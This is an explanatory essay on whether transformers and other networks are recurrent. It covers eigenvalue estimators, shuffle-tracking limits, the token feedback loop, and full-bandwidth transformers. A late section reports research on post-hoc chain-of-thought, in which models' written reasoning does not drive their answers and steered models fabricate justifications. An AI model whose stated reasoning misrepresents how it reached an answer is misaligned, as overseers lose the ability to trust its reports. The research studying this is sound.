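But when *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* ran its estimator on a simulated chain, the estimate was about 0.5, because a tiny error in A can change the eigenvalues a lot. Suppose the fit to a chain of K stages wrongly includes a connection of strength ε from the last stage back to the first. A signal then returns to where it started after K steps, multiplied by ε, so each eigenvalue satisfies λ^K = ε and has size ε^(1/K). For a chain of eight stages, an error of only 0.004 is enough to produce eigenvalues of size 0.5. The one-unit loop has a true eigenvalue of 0.5, so an estimate of 0.5 could come from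 a real loop or from a chain with a slightly inaccurate fit.

The false value also changed between the two halves of the simulated run by more than the rise seen in the rats' brains at commitment. The estimator was accurate and steady for a recurrent system with a known eigenvalue of 0.90, but it gave 0.27 instead of zero for a feedforward system with no memory.

A perfect estimate of the eigenvalue could still mislead about the wiring. Suppose two units, a and b, update as follows:

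a(t+1) = a(t) − b(t), b(t+1) = a(t) − b(t).

Each unit affects itself and the other, so the pair is fully recurrent. But if a starts at 1 and b at 0, the state (a, b) goes from (1,0) to (1,1) to (0,0). Every starting state reaches (0,0) within two steps, so both eigenvalues are zero. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* describes larger networks that also have recurrent connections but function like a feedforward chain.

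The opposite case occurs in biological neurons. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that a neuron takes time to respond, so its next state depends on its current one even in a circuit with no return connections. A linear model of such a circuit would have eigenvalues above zero.

The rise in the rats' brains therefore doesn't show that loops were holding the decision, a limitation stated in the study. Neuroscientists still disagree about how the brain holds short-term memories. According to Ritter and Chadwick (2026), neither stable self-sustaining activity nor feedforward sequences can explain how the neural code changes over time in working memory.

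A chain can't hold information for more than K steps, whereas a loop can. If the silent period in the click task outlasted the feedforward networks' input windows, those networks would perform at chance, while a recurrent network could still retain its choice. The two kinds of network would no longer be equally accurate, but the feedforward networks' failure would be better evidence about the wiring than any of the eigenvalues.

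### Layers as time steps

A transformer's layers form a chain of stages within a forward pass, so the estimator is unreliable if a researcher treats them as a time series. The eigenvalues also depend on what the researcher chooses to count as a unit before measuring anything. The three-layer stack that copies the one-unit loop produces the values 4, 1 and 3.5. Treating H1, H2 and H3 as one unit observed at three moments gives an A of 0.5, the same as for the loop, while treating them as three separate units gives a chain whose eigenvalues are all zero. Both descriptions fit the stack's activity perfectly. The single-unit description is even harder to justify for an ordinary transformer, because each layer has its own weights and no single matrix A applies throughout.

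*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* nevertheless tried this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a simpler estimator. It converted every layer's hidden state into a next-token prediction, as if that layer were the last, to find a moment comparable to commitment. In Llama, the correct answer became the top prediction for 16 of 20 true statements, and the layer where this first happened was between 20 and 28 of 32. In Qwen, it became the top prediction for only 7 of 20, first doing so between layers 24 and 27 of 28.

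The eigenvalue stayed near or above 1 across the layers, with one isolated spike in Qwen. The study rightly draws no conclusion from these numbers and relies instead on the models' known design, which has no loop within a forward pass. The measurement therefore added nothing to what was already known from the design, and even a clean rise around the layer where the answer appeared would not have been evidence of a loop.

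### Generated tokens as time steps

Generated tokens are a more reasonable choice of time step, because each token returns to the model as input. In the study, each of the five models continued a statement that was missing its last word, and the test was whether the eigenvalue rose when the answer appeared.

The first attempt treated the first generated token as the answer, but this was correct for only 5 to 13 of the 40 statements, depending on the model. The second looked for the answer anywhere in the first eight tokens. This gave 14 to 16 usable statements for each of four models but only six for Gemma, which the study left out. Across 54 tests in total, neither attempt found a significant rise in any model.

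However, the confidence intervals were 0.5 to 2.9 wide, while the median rise in the rats' brains was 0.016, so the test could have missed a rise of that size even if every model had shown one. The input was also the model's own output, the condition under which the estimator had failed on simulated systems.

The statements required answers of only a few words, so the models did no long reasoning in text. Repeating the study with long chains of thought would provide many more time steps and a clearer reason to keep intermediate results. But it would still need an estimator that works when a system produces its own input, and a comparison in which the model reads the same text without having generated it.

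## Problems that need more steps than a model has layers

A stack of layers can copy a loop's activity exactly, but only for as many steps as it has layers. This suggests a test that doesn't require access to a model's hidden states. An experimenter chooses a problem that takes n steps, each depending on the result of the previous one, and raises n far beyond the number of layers. If the model still gives the right answer at every n without writing intermediate text, the model would seem to need a loop.

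Most research on this idea uses state tracking, such as following a row of cups as someone shuffles them. The test's weak point is its assumption that tracking n shuffles takes n steps. A network may have a faster method than the obvious one of working through the shuffles one at a time.

### Combining shuffles in pairs

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Each shuffle is written as five digits, which give the old position of the cup that ends up in each place, from first to last. The shuffle 21345 swaps the first two cups, and 51234 moves the last cup to the front. Suppose a model reads the four shuffles 21345, 13245, 12354 and 51234.

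A recurrent network can keep the current row as its state and apply one shuffle at a time. In four steps, the row goes from ABCDE to BACDE, BCADE, BCAED and finally DBCAE.

A feedforward network can combine the shuffles before applying them to the cups. To combine two shuffles, it takes the digits of the first in the order the second gives. The first pair becomes 23145 and the second pair becomes 41235. Combining these gives 42315, which turns ABCDE into DBCAE. The network can work on both pairs at the same time, so it needs only two rounds.

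Each round halves the number of shuffles, so 1,024 shuffles need only 10 rounds. The method works because any two shuffles of five cups combine into a single shuffle. There are 120 possible shuffles, so a table with 14,400 entries gives the result for every pair.

Other problems have the same structure. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) depicts the shuffles as five lines that change places from one stage to the next, and proves that a tree of pairwise combinations gives their order at any stage. A chess move is also a rule for where each square gets its contents, with the square the piece left becoming empty. Two moves combine into one rule of the same form, provided the notation spells out special moves such as castling, so a game of 64 moves would take six rounds of pairwise combination. This contradicts *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent*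 (Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024), which states that following a chess game of n moves takes n sequential steps and cannot be parallelized.

### A limit for inputs of any length

The number of rounds still grows with the number of shuffles, so a model with a fixed number of layers should eventually fail. Computer scientists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. In the two relevant classes of circuit, TC⁰ and NC¹, the number of gates can grow only as a polynomial of the input length n. TC⁰ circuits have the same depth for every input length, but each gate can take any number of values and output whether most of them are 1, which makes counting easy. In NC¹ circuits, each gate takes at most two values, but the depth can grow in proportion to log n. NC¹ circuits can carry out the pairwise method for shuffles.

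William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a TC⁰ circuit can compute anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes in one forward pass, if the transformer stores its numbers with about log n bits. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines this with David Barrington's 1989 proof that the five-object problem is complete for NC¹, so a very simple translation turns any NC¹ problem into a sequence of shuffles. If such a transformer could compose shuffles correctly at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would therefore be the same class. The argument needs at least five objects. With four, a circuit can divide the work into a few stages in which the order doesn't matter, and handle each stage by counting.

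Researchers generally believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) still described this as a conjecture in November 2026. AI systems proved several major results in complexity theory that month, but the ones closest to this question don't settle it. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) covers two independent proofs about which polynomials are hard to compute by arithmetic. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a proof that finding duplicates in a list takes more than a linear number of logic gates. A fixed-depth circuit can find duplicates by comparing every pair of entries at once, so that proof doesn't separate the two classes.

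The limit also depends on numerical precision. With about log n bits, a transformer can average over all n tokens accurately enough to count. With a fixed number of bits it can't, and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) cites a proof that such transformers fall into a smaller class, AC⁰. Mathematicians have proved, without assuming any conjecture, that AC⁰ circuits can't even compute whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. Real chips use a fixed number of bits, often 16, but 16 is also log₂ of 65,536, so either assumption about precision could fit at ordinary text lengths.

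The theory is about inputs of unbounded length. For any single length, a large enough circuit of fixed depth can store the answer to every input. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* therefore warns that the theoretical limit doesn't explain a model's errors on a particular finite test.

### How many shuffles a stack can handle

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate how much depth is enough for a given length. Their result covers all regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. The cups are an example, with 120 states. For strings of n symbols, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with

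4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A second version repeats one block of eight layers about log₂ n times, so the same weights work at every length.

By this formula, 45 layers are enough for 1,024 shuffles and 100 layers for about 8.4 million. Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives limits of 107 symbols for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, but it leaves out the rounding, and with rounding the formula guarantees only 64 and about 262,000. A model with a hundred layers could in principle handle any sequence of shuffles that an experimenter is likely to try, so a correct answer would not be evidence of a loop.

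Merrill and Sabharwal prove a similar result for graph connectivity, the problem of whether a route exists between two points in a network. The obvious method follows the links one by one. Their transformer first finds all pairs of points with a route of at most one link, then two, then four and so on, by joining routes it has already found. This takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points. The construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, or about 2.1 million for 128 points, so context length would limit most models long before the number of layers did.

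### What training finds

A transformer that someone could construct is not always one that training will produce. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this by training ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles. They used the 60 shuffles of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, which are as hard to compose as the full 120. For each depth, they took the best of several training runs and recorded the last position at which the model's running answer was still right at least 95% of the time. Their results lay close to the line

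layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

| Layers | Shuffles guaranteed by the construction | Shuffles on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 23 |
| 12 | 2 | 55 |
| 24 | 16 | 313 |
| 100 | 8.4 million | 18 million (far outside the tested range) |

At these depths the trained models did much better than the construction guarantees, so they must have learned a more efficient method. Extra width helped much less. In six-layer models, doubling the length of the hidden states added only about seven shuffles.

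He and colleagues found a similar ceiling in smaller experiments with the same 60 shuffles. Their transformers lost track after about 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. The ceiling stayed roughly the same on longer inputs, and it appeared even though the models were given the correct running answer at every position during training. All three models tracked more shuffles than they had layers without looping, so doing this is not enough to show that a model loops. It is more useful to check whether the ceiling rises when layers are added, which suggests that the model is using depth to track the state.

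Training can also fail to find a solution that exists. He and colleagues gave four-layer transformers two other problems with 60 possible answers and sequences of 128 steps. The models perfectly solved the first, a counter that returns to zero after 60. The second combined the 12 even shuffles of four objects with a counter that returns to zero after five. A circuit of fixed depth can solve this problem at any length, but the models were right only a quarter of the time. A model that ignored the order of the steps could still narrow the 60 answers to four, and guessing among those four would give the same score. For the even shuffles of five objects, a model that ignored the order couldn't rule out any answers, and the models performed at chance.

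*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* cites a 2023 finding by Liu and colleagues that trained models learn shortcuts that work at training lengths but fail beyond them. Length generalisation, the ability to handle longer inputs than those in training, can therefore help identify recurrence, but it is not a reliable test. A network that has learned the correct update for one shuffle can apply it any number of times, while a shortcut learned on 100 shuffles may not extend to 200. But a recurrent network can also fail on long inputs if it has learned the update only approximately and its errors build up, and a deep transformer can succeed at twice its training length if it has layers to spare.

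Large language models can fail on problems that need far fewer steps than they have layers. He and colleagues described the even-shuffle problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. Without written reasoning, no model scored above 3% on even four rotations, compared with 1.7% for guessing. The models did just as badly on the problem that needs only a counter, so a shortage of layers can't explain the failure. When Qwen3-32B could write out its reasoning, which gave it a loop through its own text, it scored 62% on four rotations but still only 29% on eight.

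### A meaning that arrives too late

Mozer and colleagues argue that a model can also fail before it runs out of layers, because once a state has moved up to a higher layer, the lower layers at later tokens can't read it.

Their main example is a 2025 conversation with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user writes that Fred took the day off work, pulled out his fishing pole and drove to the bank. When the user asks what Fred should wear on his feet, the model takes the bank to be a riverbank. When the user then asks whether Fred will find an ATM at this bank, the model replies that he very probably will.

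Mozer and colleagues explain the mistake using a study of Gemma 2 9B by Lepori and colleagues. In the early layers, the hidden state for an ambiguous word like "bank" was a mixture of its meanings, and only the deeper layers settled on one. Suppose the model settles on "river bank" at layer 6. When it later processes "ATM", its first few layers can read only the mixture, and they may connect the cash machine with a money bank. Deeper layers can read the correct meaning, but by then the model may already have computed much of the wrong answer. A connection from a deep layer to a shallow one at the next token would solve this. Repeating the layers within one forward pass would not help, because the state would still have to move up through the repetitions.

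The account is plausible, but the conversation is weak evidence about the model's architecture. The inference has only two steps, and Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer models are much less likely to get it wrong, so better training may be enough to prevent the error.

Another of their examples has even less to do with depth. Gemini 3 Fast, asked to think of a number, answered "lower" to guesses of 60 and 41, then "higher" to 70, but no number is both below 41 and above 70. To stay consistent, the model needed only the smallest guess it had answered with "lower" and the largest it had answered with "higher". Attention can find both without going through the guesses in order.

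### Recurrent models with the same limit

A model can have step recurrence and still face the same theoretical limit as a transformer. Mamba and the earlier S4, both state-space models, are examples. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) places both in TC⁰, so neither can compose shuffles of five objects at every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same.

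The reason is that their updates are linear. In a simple version, each number in the state follows the rule h(t) = a(t) × h(t−1) + b(t), where a(t) and b(t) depend only on the current token. After three tokens, the state is

h(3) = a(3)a(2)a(1)h(0) + a(3)a(2)b(1) + a(3)b(2) + b(3).

A circuit can calculate every a and b without using any earlier state, then do all the multiplications and additions within a fixed depth. Although the computation is recurrent, a shallow stack of layers could do the same thing. A more general update, in which the previous state can change how the next token affects the state, may not reduce to a formula like this.

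Zhang and colleagues identify similar limitations in the Linear Transformer and RWKV, which researchers also describe as recurrent. They propose the term "recurrence-completeness" for the ability to represent any recurrent function. The shuffle test comes closer to measuring this ability than to detecting recurrence, so a model that fails it may still have a loop.

### Writing the steps down

An ordinary transformer can get past the limit by generating text. The main theoretical result comes from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises it, transformers that can write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In the cup problem, the model writes down the row after every shuffle, so each forward pass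 applies only one shuffle. Small transformers that He and colleagues trained to do this made no errors at any tested length, up to 128 shuffles.

About log n extra rounds of layers are enough for the shuffles, but the text has to be longer than that. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer that writes only about log n tokens is still in TC⁰. Ten tokens with two possible values each, for example, can form only 1,024 texts, and a circuit can check all of them at once to find the one the model would have written. With about log n tokens, the number of possible texts grows only polynomially in n, so the circuit stays within the permitted size.

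The text must also contain the information needed for the next step. Zhang and colleagues contrast a hidden state, which holds everything the model has worked out so far, with a token, which may hold only part of it. They use the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. A model that writes down the numbers can always continue the sequence. If it writes only whether each number is greater than 1,000, it has to start again from the beginning to find the next number.

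He and colleagues also trained four-layer models to write down the running result only at regular intervals, and none did better than chance. Lack of depth is unlikely to be the reason, at least for short intervals, because their four-layer models could compose about 30 shuffles in one pass without writing anything. Their theory requires the written text to grow with the input but doesn't require a token for every shuffle, so the failure probably came from training.

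### Evaluating a circuit of logic gates

Shuffles need so few rounds that a convincing test requires a problem whose steps nobody knows how to combine. Merrill and Sabharwal mention several candidates, including the evaluation of a circuit. In one version, the model reads a list of gates and must give the value of the last one. Each gate takes two earlier values and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise, an operation called NAND. If the list starts with g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 0, the next four gates might be:

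- g₃ = NAND(g₁, g₂) = 1
- g₄ = NAND(g₁, g₃) = 0
- g₅ = NAND(g₃, g₄) = 1
- g₆ = NAND(g₃, g₅) = 0

A model with a loop and enough memory for the earlier values can work through the list in order. Combining gates in pairs doesn't help in general, because the effect of a block depends on every earlier value it uses. The result of combining two shuffles can always be written in five digits, but a table for a block that uses 50 earlier values would need 2⁵⁰ rows, about a million billion.

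Circuit evaluation is complete for P, so a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P. NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a depth that grows no faster than some power of log n. Unless NC equals P, no transformer whose depth grows that slowly can evaluate circuits of every size.

An experimenter would have to choose circuits whose gates refer far back in the list. If each gate used only the last few values, the model would need to track only those values, and the pairwise method would work again. Random circuits may also be easier than they look. A NAND gate outputs 1 whenever either input is 0, so the final answer might depend on only a few gates.

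In the terms used by He and colleagues, a problem is inherently serial if no shallow circuit can solve every example of it, and maximally serial if no shallow circuit can do noticeably better than guessing on typical examples. Composing even shuffles of five objects is maximally serial, assuming a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The proof turns any sequence into a random one by inserting a random shuffle and its reverse between each pair of neighbours, so a circuit that did well on random sequences could be used to solve the hardest ones. Completeness for P doesn't guarantee that typical examples are hard, so an experimenter has to choose between a problem that is hard on average but has a shortcut, and one that has no known shortcut but may often be easy.

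Theory is also poor at predicting which problems are hard for language models. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave five models twelve standard algorithmic problems and compared the length of their written answers with the problems' worst-case running times. The rank correlations were only between 0.008 and 0.213, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. One model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy at sorting a list than at subset sum, a much harder problem in theory. Running time measures total work rather than the longest chain of dependent steps, so these results don't show that depth is irrelevant. But they suggest testing ordinary transformers of several depths on the same circuits instead of relying on theory to predict where they will fail.

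If a model kept evaluating suitable circuits correctly at depths where all those transformers failed, a loop would be the most likely explanation, but the experimenter would still need to know where the loop was. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* proposes a system in which a language model reads each event and a separate "exact-state layer" tracks the result. Such a system could pass a state-tracking test of any length even if the language model inside it had no loop.

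## The loop through generated text in an ordinary transformer

The number of layers in an ordinary transformer limits how many sequential steps it can compute in one forward pass. Generating text gets around this limit, because each generated token becomes input to the next forward pass. Whether this makes the transformer recurrent depends on what information is fed back and how early a layer it can reach.

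### Which states can reach which

Suppose the toy transformer with four layers has read "The cup fell" and chosen "and" as the next token. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, give a rule for what the new column can use. When a model computes layer ℓ at position t, the earlier hidden states it can reach are

R(t, ℓ) = {(t′, ℓ′) : t′ < t and ℓ′ < ℓ}.

Layer ℓ can use hidden states from every earlier position, but only those in layers below ℓ. At "and", layer 1 can use none of the twelve earlier hidden states, only the identities of the three earlier tokens. Layer 2 can use three of the hidden states, layer 3 six and layer 4 nine. No layer uses the three in the top row. The one at "fell" still matters because the model used it to choose "and", but those at "The" and "cup" have no effect on anything the model writes.

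A result that first appears at layer 3 can therefore pass to layer 4 at a later token, but it can't return to layer 1 unless the model writes it out as text. Wang and colleagues call such results "depth-frozen".

A prompt can't change these routes. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes prompts that induce a kind of recursion in a model's behaviour, and distinguishes this from recurrent feedback in a network. Every forward pass under such a prompt still runs through the same one-way grid.

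### How much each route can carry

Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, usually stored in 16 bits each.

| What the model produces at each token | Maximum size | Where later tokens can use it |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen token | 17 bits | From the bottom layer up |
| Keys and values in the cache | 1,048,576 bits (128 KiB) | Only above the layer that produced them |
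| Top-layer hidden state | 65,536 bits | Nowhere |

The token carries at most 17 bits (log₂ 128,000 is about 17). The cache holds much more because it stores 2,048 numbers at each of the 32 layers. The model would need nearly 3,900 tokens to write out a single top-layer state in full.

These figures are upper limits, and many problems need far less. Five cups can stand in 120 orders, which takes only 7 bits to record, so one token could in principle carry the whole state of the cup problem. Passing an intermediate result through tokens is most limiting when the result is large or hard to put into words.

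### Whether the text counts as a state

The main argument against calling generation recurrent is that the text determines the cache. *Cartridges* (2025) explains that each new token only adds to the cache. If a person had typed the same words, the cache would contain the same numbers.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) instead treats the cache as a state and describes generation as a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current one. This description is accurate but doesn't show much, because any process becomes Markov if its state includes its entire history.

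Zhang and colleagues are often more cautious than the title of their paper, which equates generation plus chain of thought with recurrence. Zhang and colleagues define a recurrent model as one that computes its state from earlier states, and an autoregressive model as one that computes it from earlier tokens:

- **Recurrent:** h(t) = g(h(t−1), …, h(t−k))
- **Autoregressive:** h(t) = g(o(t−1), …, o(t−k))

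Ordinary generation therefore doesn't meet their definition of recurrence. Written reasoning approximates it, but only when the text contains everything the next step needs. How close a model comes to recurrence then depends on what it writes as well as on its design. For example, a model is close to recurrent if it writes down the row of cups after every shuffle, but not if it just writes "done" each time.

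Later tokens can also use what the lower layers computed for earlier ones, which the autoregressive formula leaves out. Suppose a model is drafting a letter, and at the tenth token its layer 20 computes that the letter will end in a refusal, though nothing in the text indicates this yet. At the fiftieth token, layers 21 and above can use this result without recomputing it. The cache can therefore carry forward a plan that isn't yet in the text. Running the model on the same text would always reproduce the plan, so it isn't an independent memory.

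An ordinary transformer has no step recurrence, because any hidden result it passes on can be recomputed from the text alone. If the text counts as part of the system, it is therefore the system's entire state.

Merkx and Frank (2020), in *Human Sentence Processing*, explain that an older kind of recurrent network combines each new word with a hidden state of limited size, so information about earlier words tends to fade, whereas attention can reach every earlier word directly. They trained small recurrent networks and transformers, with about 9.6 million weights in the single-layer versions, and compared them at equal skill in predicting text. The transformers better predicted how long people took to read each word at their own pace and how strongly their brains responded to it. They had no such advantage on eye movements, or on the shorter sentences in the self-paced test. Human brains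 have loops, but a close match between a model's predictions and human reading is no evidence that the model has them too.

### The text loop in judgements about consciousness

In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers grants that language models have "a limited form of recurrence" because their outputs return as inputs. He still counts the lack of recurrent processing among the strongest objections to the view that they are conscious. He suggests that each of six features, including recurrent processing, has at least a one-in-three chance of being necessary for consciousness, and that a typical language model of 2023 lacked all six. If the six chances were independent, the probability that none of the features is necessary would be at most (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. Accepting the text loop as real recurrence would leave five missing features and raise this limit to (2/3)⁵, or about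 13%. Chalmers warns against taking such numbers too seriously, but by this estimate the status of the text loop makes only a modest difference to his conclusion.

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, derived a list of "indicator properties" from several theories of consciousness and checked AI systems for them. Their analysis suggested that no AI system at the time was conscious, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators. One indicator is algorithmic recurrence, meaning recurrence in the computation rather than the hardware. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that older recurrent networks have this property in a limited sense and that a transformer's forward pass does not have it. That assessment treats the forward pass as the whole system, so it leaves out the loop through generated text.

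Butlin, Chalmers and colleagues returned to the subject in a 2025 journal article. *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the article sets out the theories, while the verdicts on particular systems come from the 2023 report. According to the essay, transformers are feedforward and only "simulate" feedback when they read their own output.

That seems right for Lamme's recurrent processing theory. In vision, the brain's guess about what an object is can feed back and refine its estimate of the object's colour. A generated token instead starts a new column and leaves the earlier columns unchanged. But according to the essay, Mamba probably does have the recurrence the theory requires, although it has the same theoretical limit on shuffles as a transformer. This indicator is therefore better evidence of a model's wiring than of what the model can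 compute.

*Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) draws another argument from integrated information theory. Under this theory, two people who exchange words don't form a single consciousness, and the paper argues that the parts of a transformer are similarly limited in how they can exchange information. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the theory excludes the pair on the grounds that each brain on its own has a higher φs. A forward pass on its own has a φs of zero, so it wouldn't have a higher φs than a loop that included the text. The stronger objection is that the theory applies to the chip rather than to the model running on it.

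### Recomputing a finished text in one pass

To test whether a model passes hidden state from token to token, an engineer can save the hidden states while the model writes, discard the cache, run the finished text through the model in a single parallel pass, and compare the new hidden states with the saved ones.

When all the columns start together, an ordinary transformer reproduces its hidden states up to rounding error. A model with step recurrence generally doesn't, because each column needs a result from the previous column that isn't available yet. In a control run by Wang and colleagues, the rounding error was about 1%, so a small mismatch is not evidence of recurrence.

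The test can miss two kinds of recurrent model. A looped transformer passes because every position can go through the repeated layers at the same time. Mamba can pass if the engineer uses the parallel form of its linear updates. A clear failure is more informative than a pass, if the engineer has used the same weights and ruled out other causes, such as a compressed cache.

People without access to hidden states could try a weaker version of the test if a service reports token probabilities both for text the model generates and for text a user submits. They could submit the model's output back to it and compare the two sets of probabilities, which should agree for an ordinary transformer.

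Passing the test shows only that the text contains everything the generation loop carried from one step to the next, not that the loop did nothing. A 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens goes through a chain of 32,000 layer computations, while the parallel pass goes through a chain of only 32. The parallel pass can be shorter because it starts with the finished text, in which all 1,000 tokens have already been chosen.

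### Answers that come before the reasoning

Researchers can test whether the answer depends on the written steps by changing those steps. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried this on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, a social act was acceptable, a sentence about sport was plausible, or a conclusion followed from its premises.

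They also looked for the answer in the hidden states before the model had written any reasoning. At the last token of the prompt, they averaged the hidden states for questions that the model went on to answer with "yes", and subtracted the average for "no". They then scored new questions by how closely their hidden states pointed in the direction of this difference. The AUC in the table is the chance that a question the model will answer with "yes" scores higher than one it will answer with "no", so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. All figures are averages over the five models.

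| Task | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with it | AUC before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.996 |
| Social judgements | 86% | 86% | 0.996 |
| Sport | 72% | 82% | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.748 |

On anachronisms and social judgements, the answer was almost fully predictable before the reasoning began, and the reasoning hardly improved accuracy. On logical deduction, the answer was much less predictable, which suggests that the model did more of the computation while writing. The sport questions fit this pattern less well, because the reasoning raised accuracy by 9 points even though the answer was mostly predictable beforehand.

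Cox and colleagues then took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed. Gemma 2 9B changed the most, with 52% of its answers on sport, but this probably exaggerates how much it relied on its reasoning. It got only 22% of the sport questions wrong when it answered directly, so a need for the reasoning could explain changes in only about a quarter of its correct answers. The dots may have confused the model and caused some of the other changes.

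By contrast, replacing the reasoning with a misleading version changed more than half the answers on the anachronisms task in every model, even though this was one of the tasks where the models needed reasoning least. Inserting false steps can therefore show that the text can influence the answer, but not that the model normally depends on it.

Finally, they pushed the hidden states towards "yes" or "no" while the model was writing. This changed answers more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction did. To justify one wrong answer, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning stayed true but the answer didn't follow from it, which suggests that the push affected the answer without going through the text.

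These results fit the idea that the cache carries forward an answer the model hasn't yet stated, but they don't prove it. Cox and colleagues applied the push at every generated token, including those that stated the answer, so they may have changed the final choice directly. A better test would alter only the cache entries from before the reasoning. The findings also may not extend to models trained to reason at length, because in the one such model they tried, they had some success predicting the answer but little success changing it.

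When written steps do help, it is partly because they make a result available to the lowest layers. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) compared transformers trained with and without written reasoning. A classifier could read the final answer from every layer when the reasoning was already in the text, but only from the later layers when there was no written reasoning.

### Feeding the top state back

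Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built a transformer that returns its top-layer state along with the chosen token. Let e(t) be the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the bottom of the stack, and h(t−1) the top-layer state from the previous position. The input to the stack is

u(t) = W_H h(t−1) ⊙ σ(W_G e(t)).

W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ converts each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The token therefore controls how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. If W_H h(t−1) is (2, −1) and the token sets the multipliers to 0.9 and 0.1, the input is (1.8, −0.1).

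This gives every layer at the new token access to results from the top of the stack. The chain of computations is as long as in ordinary generation, about T × L steps for T tokens and L layers, but each token can pass more information to the next. Each hidden state has 1,536 numbers, so at 16 bits per number the model can pass on about 24,600 bits instead of 17.

Training such a model directly would be slow, because the positions would have to be processed one at a time. Wang and colleagues instead run the whole text through the model several times, processing all positions in parallel each time. The first pass is ordinary. In each later pass, they shift the top-layer states from the previous pass one position to the right, combine them with the tokens there, and run the stack again. With k passes, a state can affect inputs up to k − 1 positions later.

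The models had 1 billion parameters and 24 layers, and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. Most of the training used a single pass, which reduced the compute needed. A model trained with only one-pass and two-pass batches became unstable when the feedback ran for more passes. When 3% of the batches used three passes, a model trained on 200 billion tokens remained stable for 1,000 passes. The same mixture failed at 400 billion tokens, where the model needed either more three-pass training or a final stage with four passes.

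The table gives the percentage of problems solved after further training to follow instructions. GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, while HumanEval and MBPP test programming.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | 68.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens, feedback off | 68.1 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 |
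| Same model, feedback on | 70.7 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 41.4 |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison, because the weights are identical and only the feedback differs. Across three versions of the model, turning the feedback on improved 11 of 12 scores and slowed generation by only about 2%. But the individual gains were small. The rise of 3.6 points on MATH-500 amounts to 18 problems. Comparing the full-bandwidth model with the ordinary one trained on 400 billion tokens also favors the full-bandwidth model, because its extra passes used as much computation as ordinary training on 600 billion tokens.

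Another experiment tested whether the hidden state reaches the bottom of the stack. Each text set a value, continued with irrelevant operations and ended with a colon. In ordinary processing, a classifier that saw only the model's input at the colon could only guess the value, because every text ended with the same token. After one step of feedback, the classifier was right at least 99.6% of the time on two tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that this shows the information was available in the input but doesn't show that the model used it.

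### Replacing the loop with three passes

The full-bandwidth transformer fails the recomputation test. An ordinary pass over its finished text doesn't reproduce the cache, because each generated token also depended on a hidden state that the text doesn't contain. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) describes a similar design, which feeds the state from a chosen layer into the processing of the next token. That design should fail the test for the same reason.

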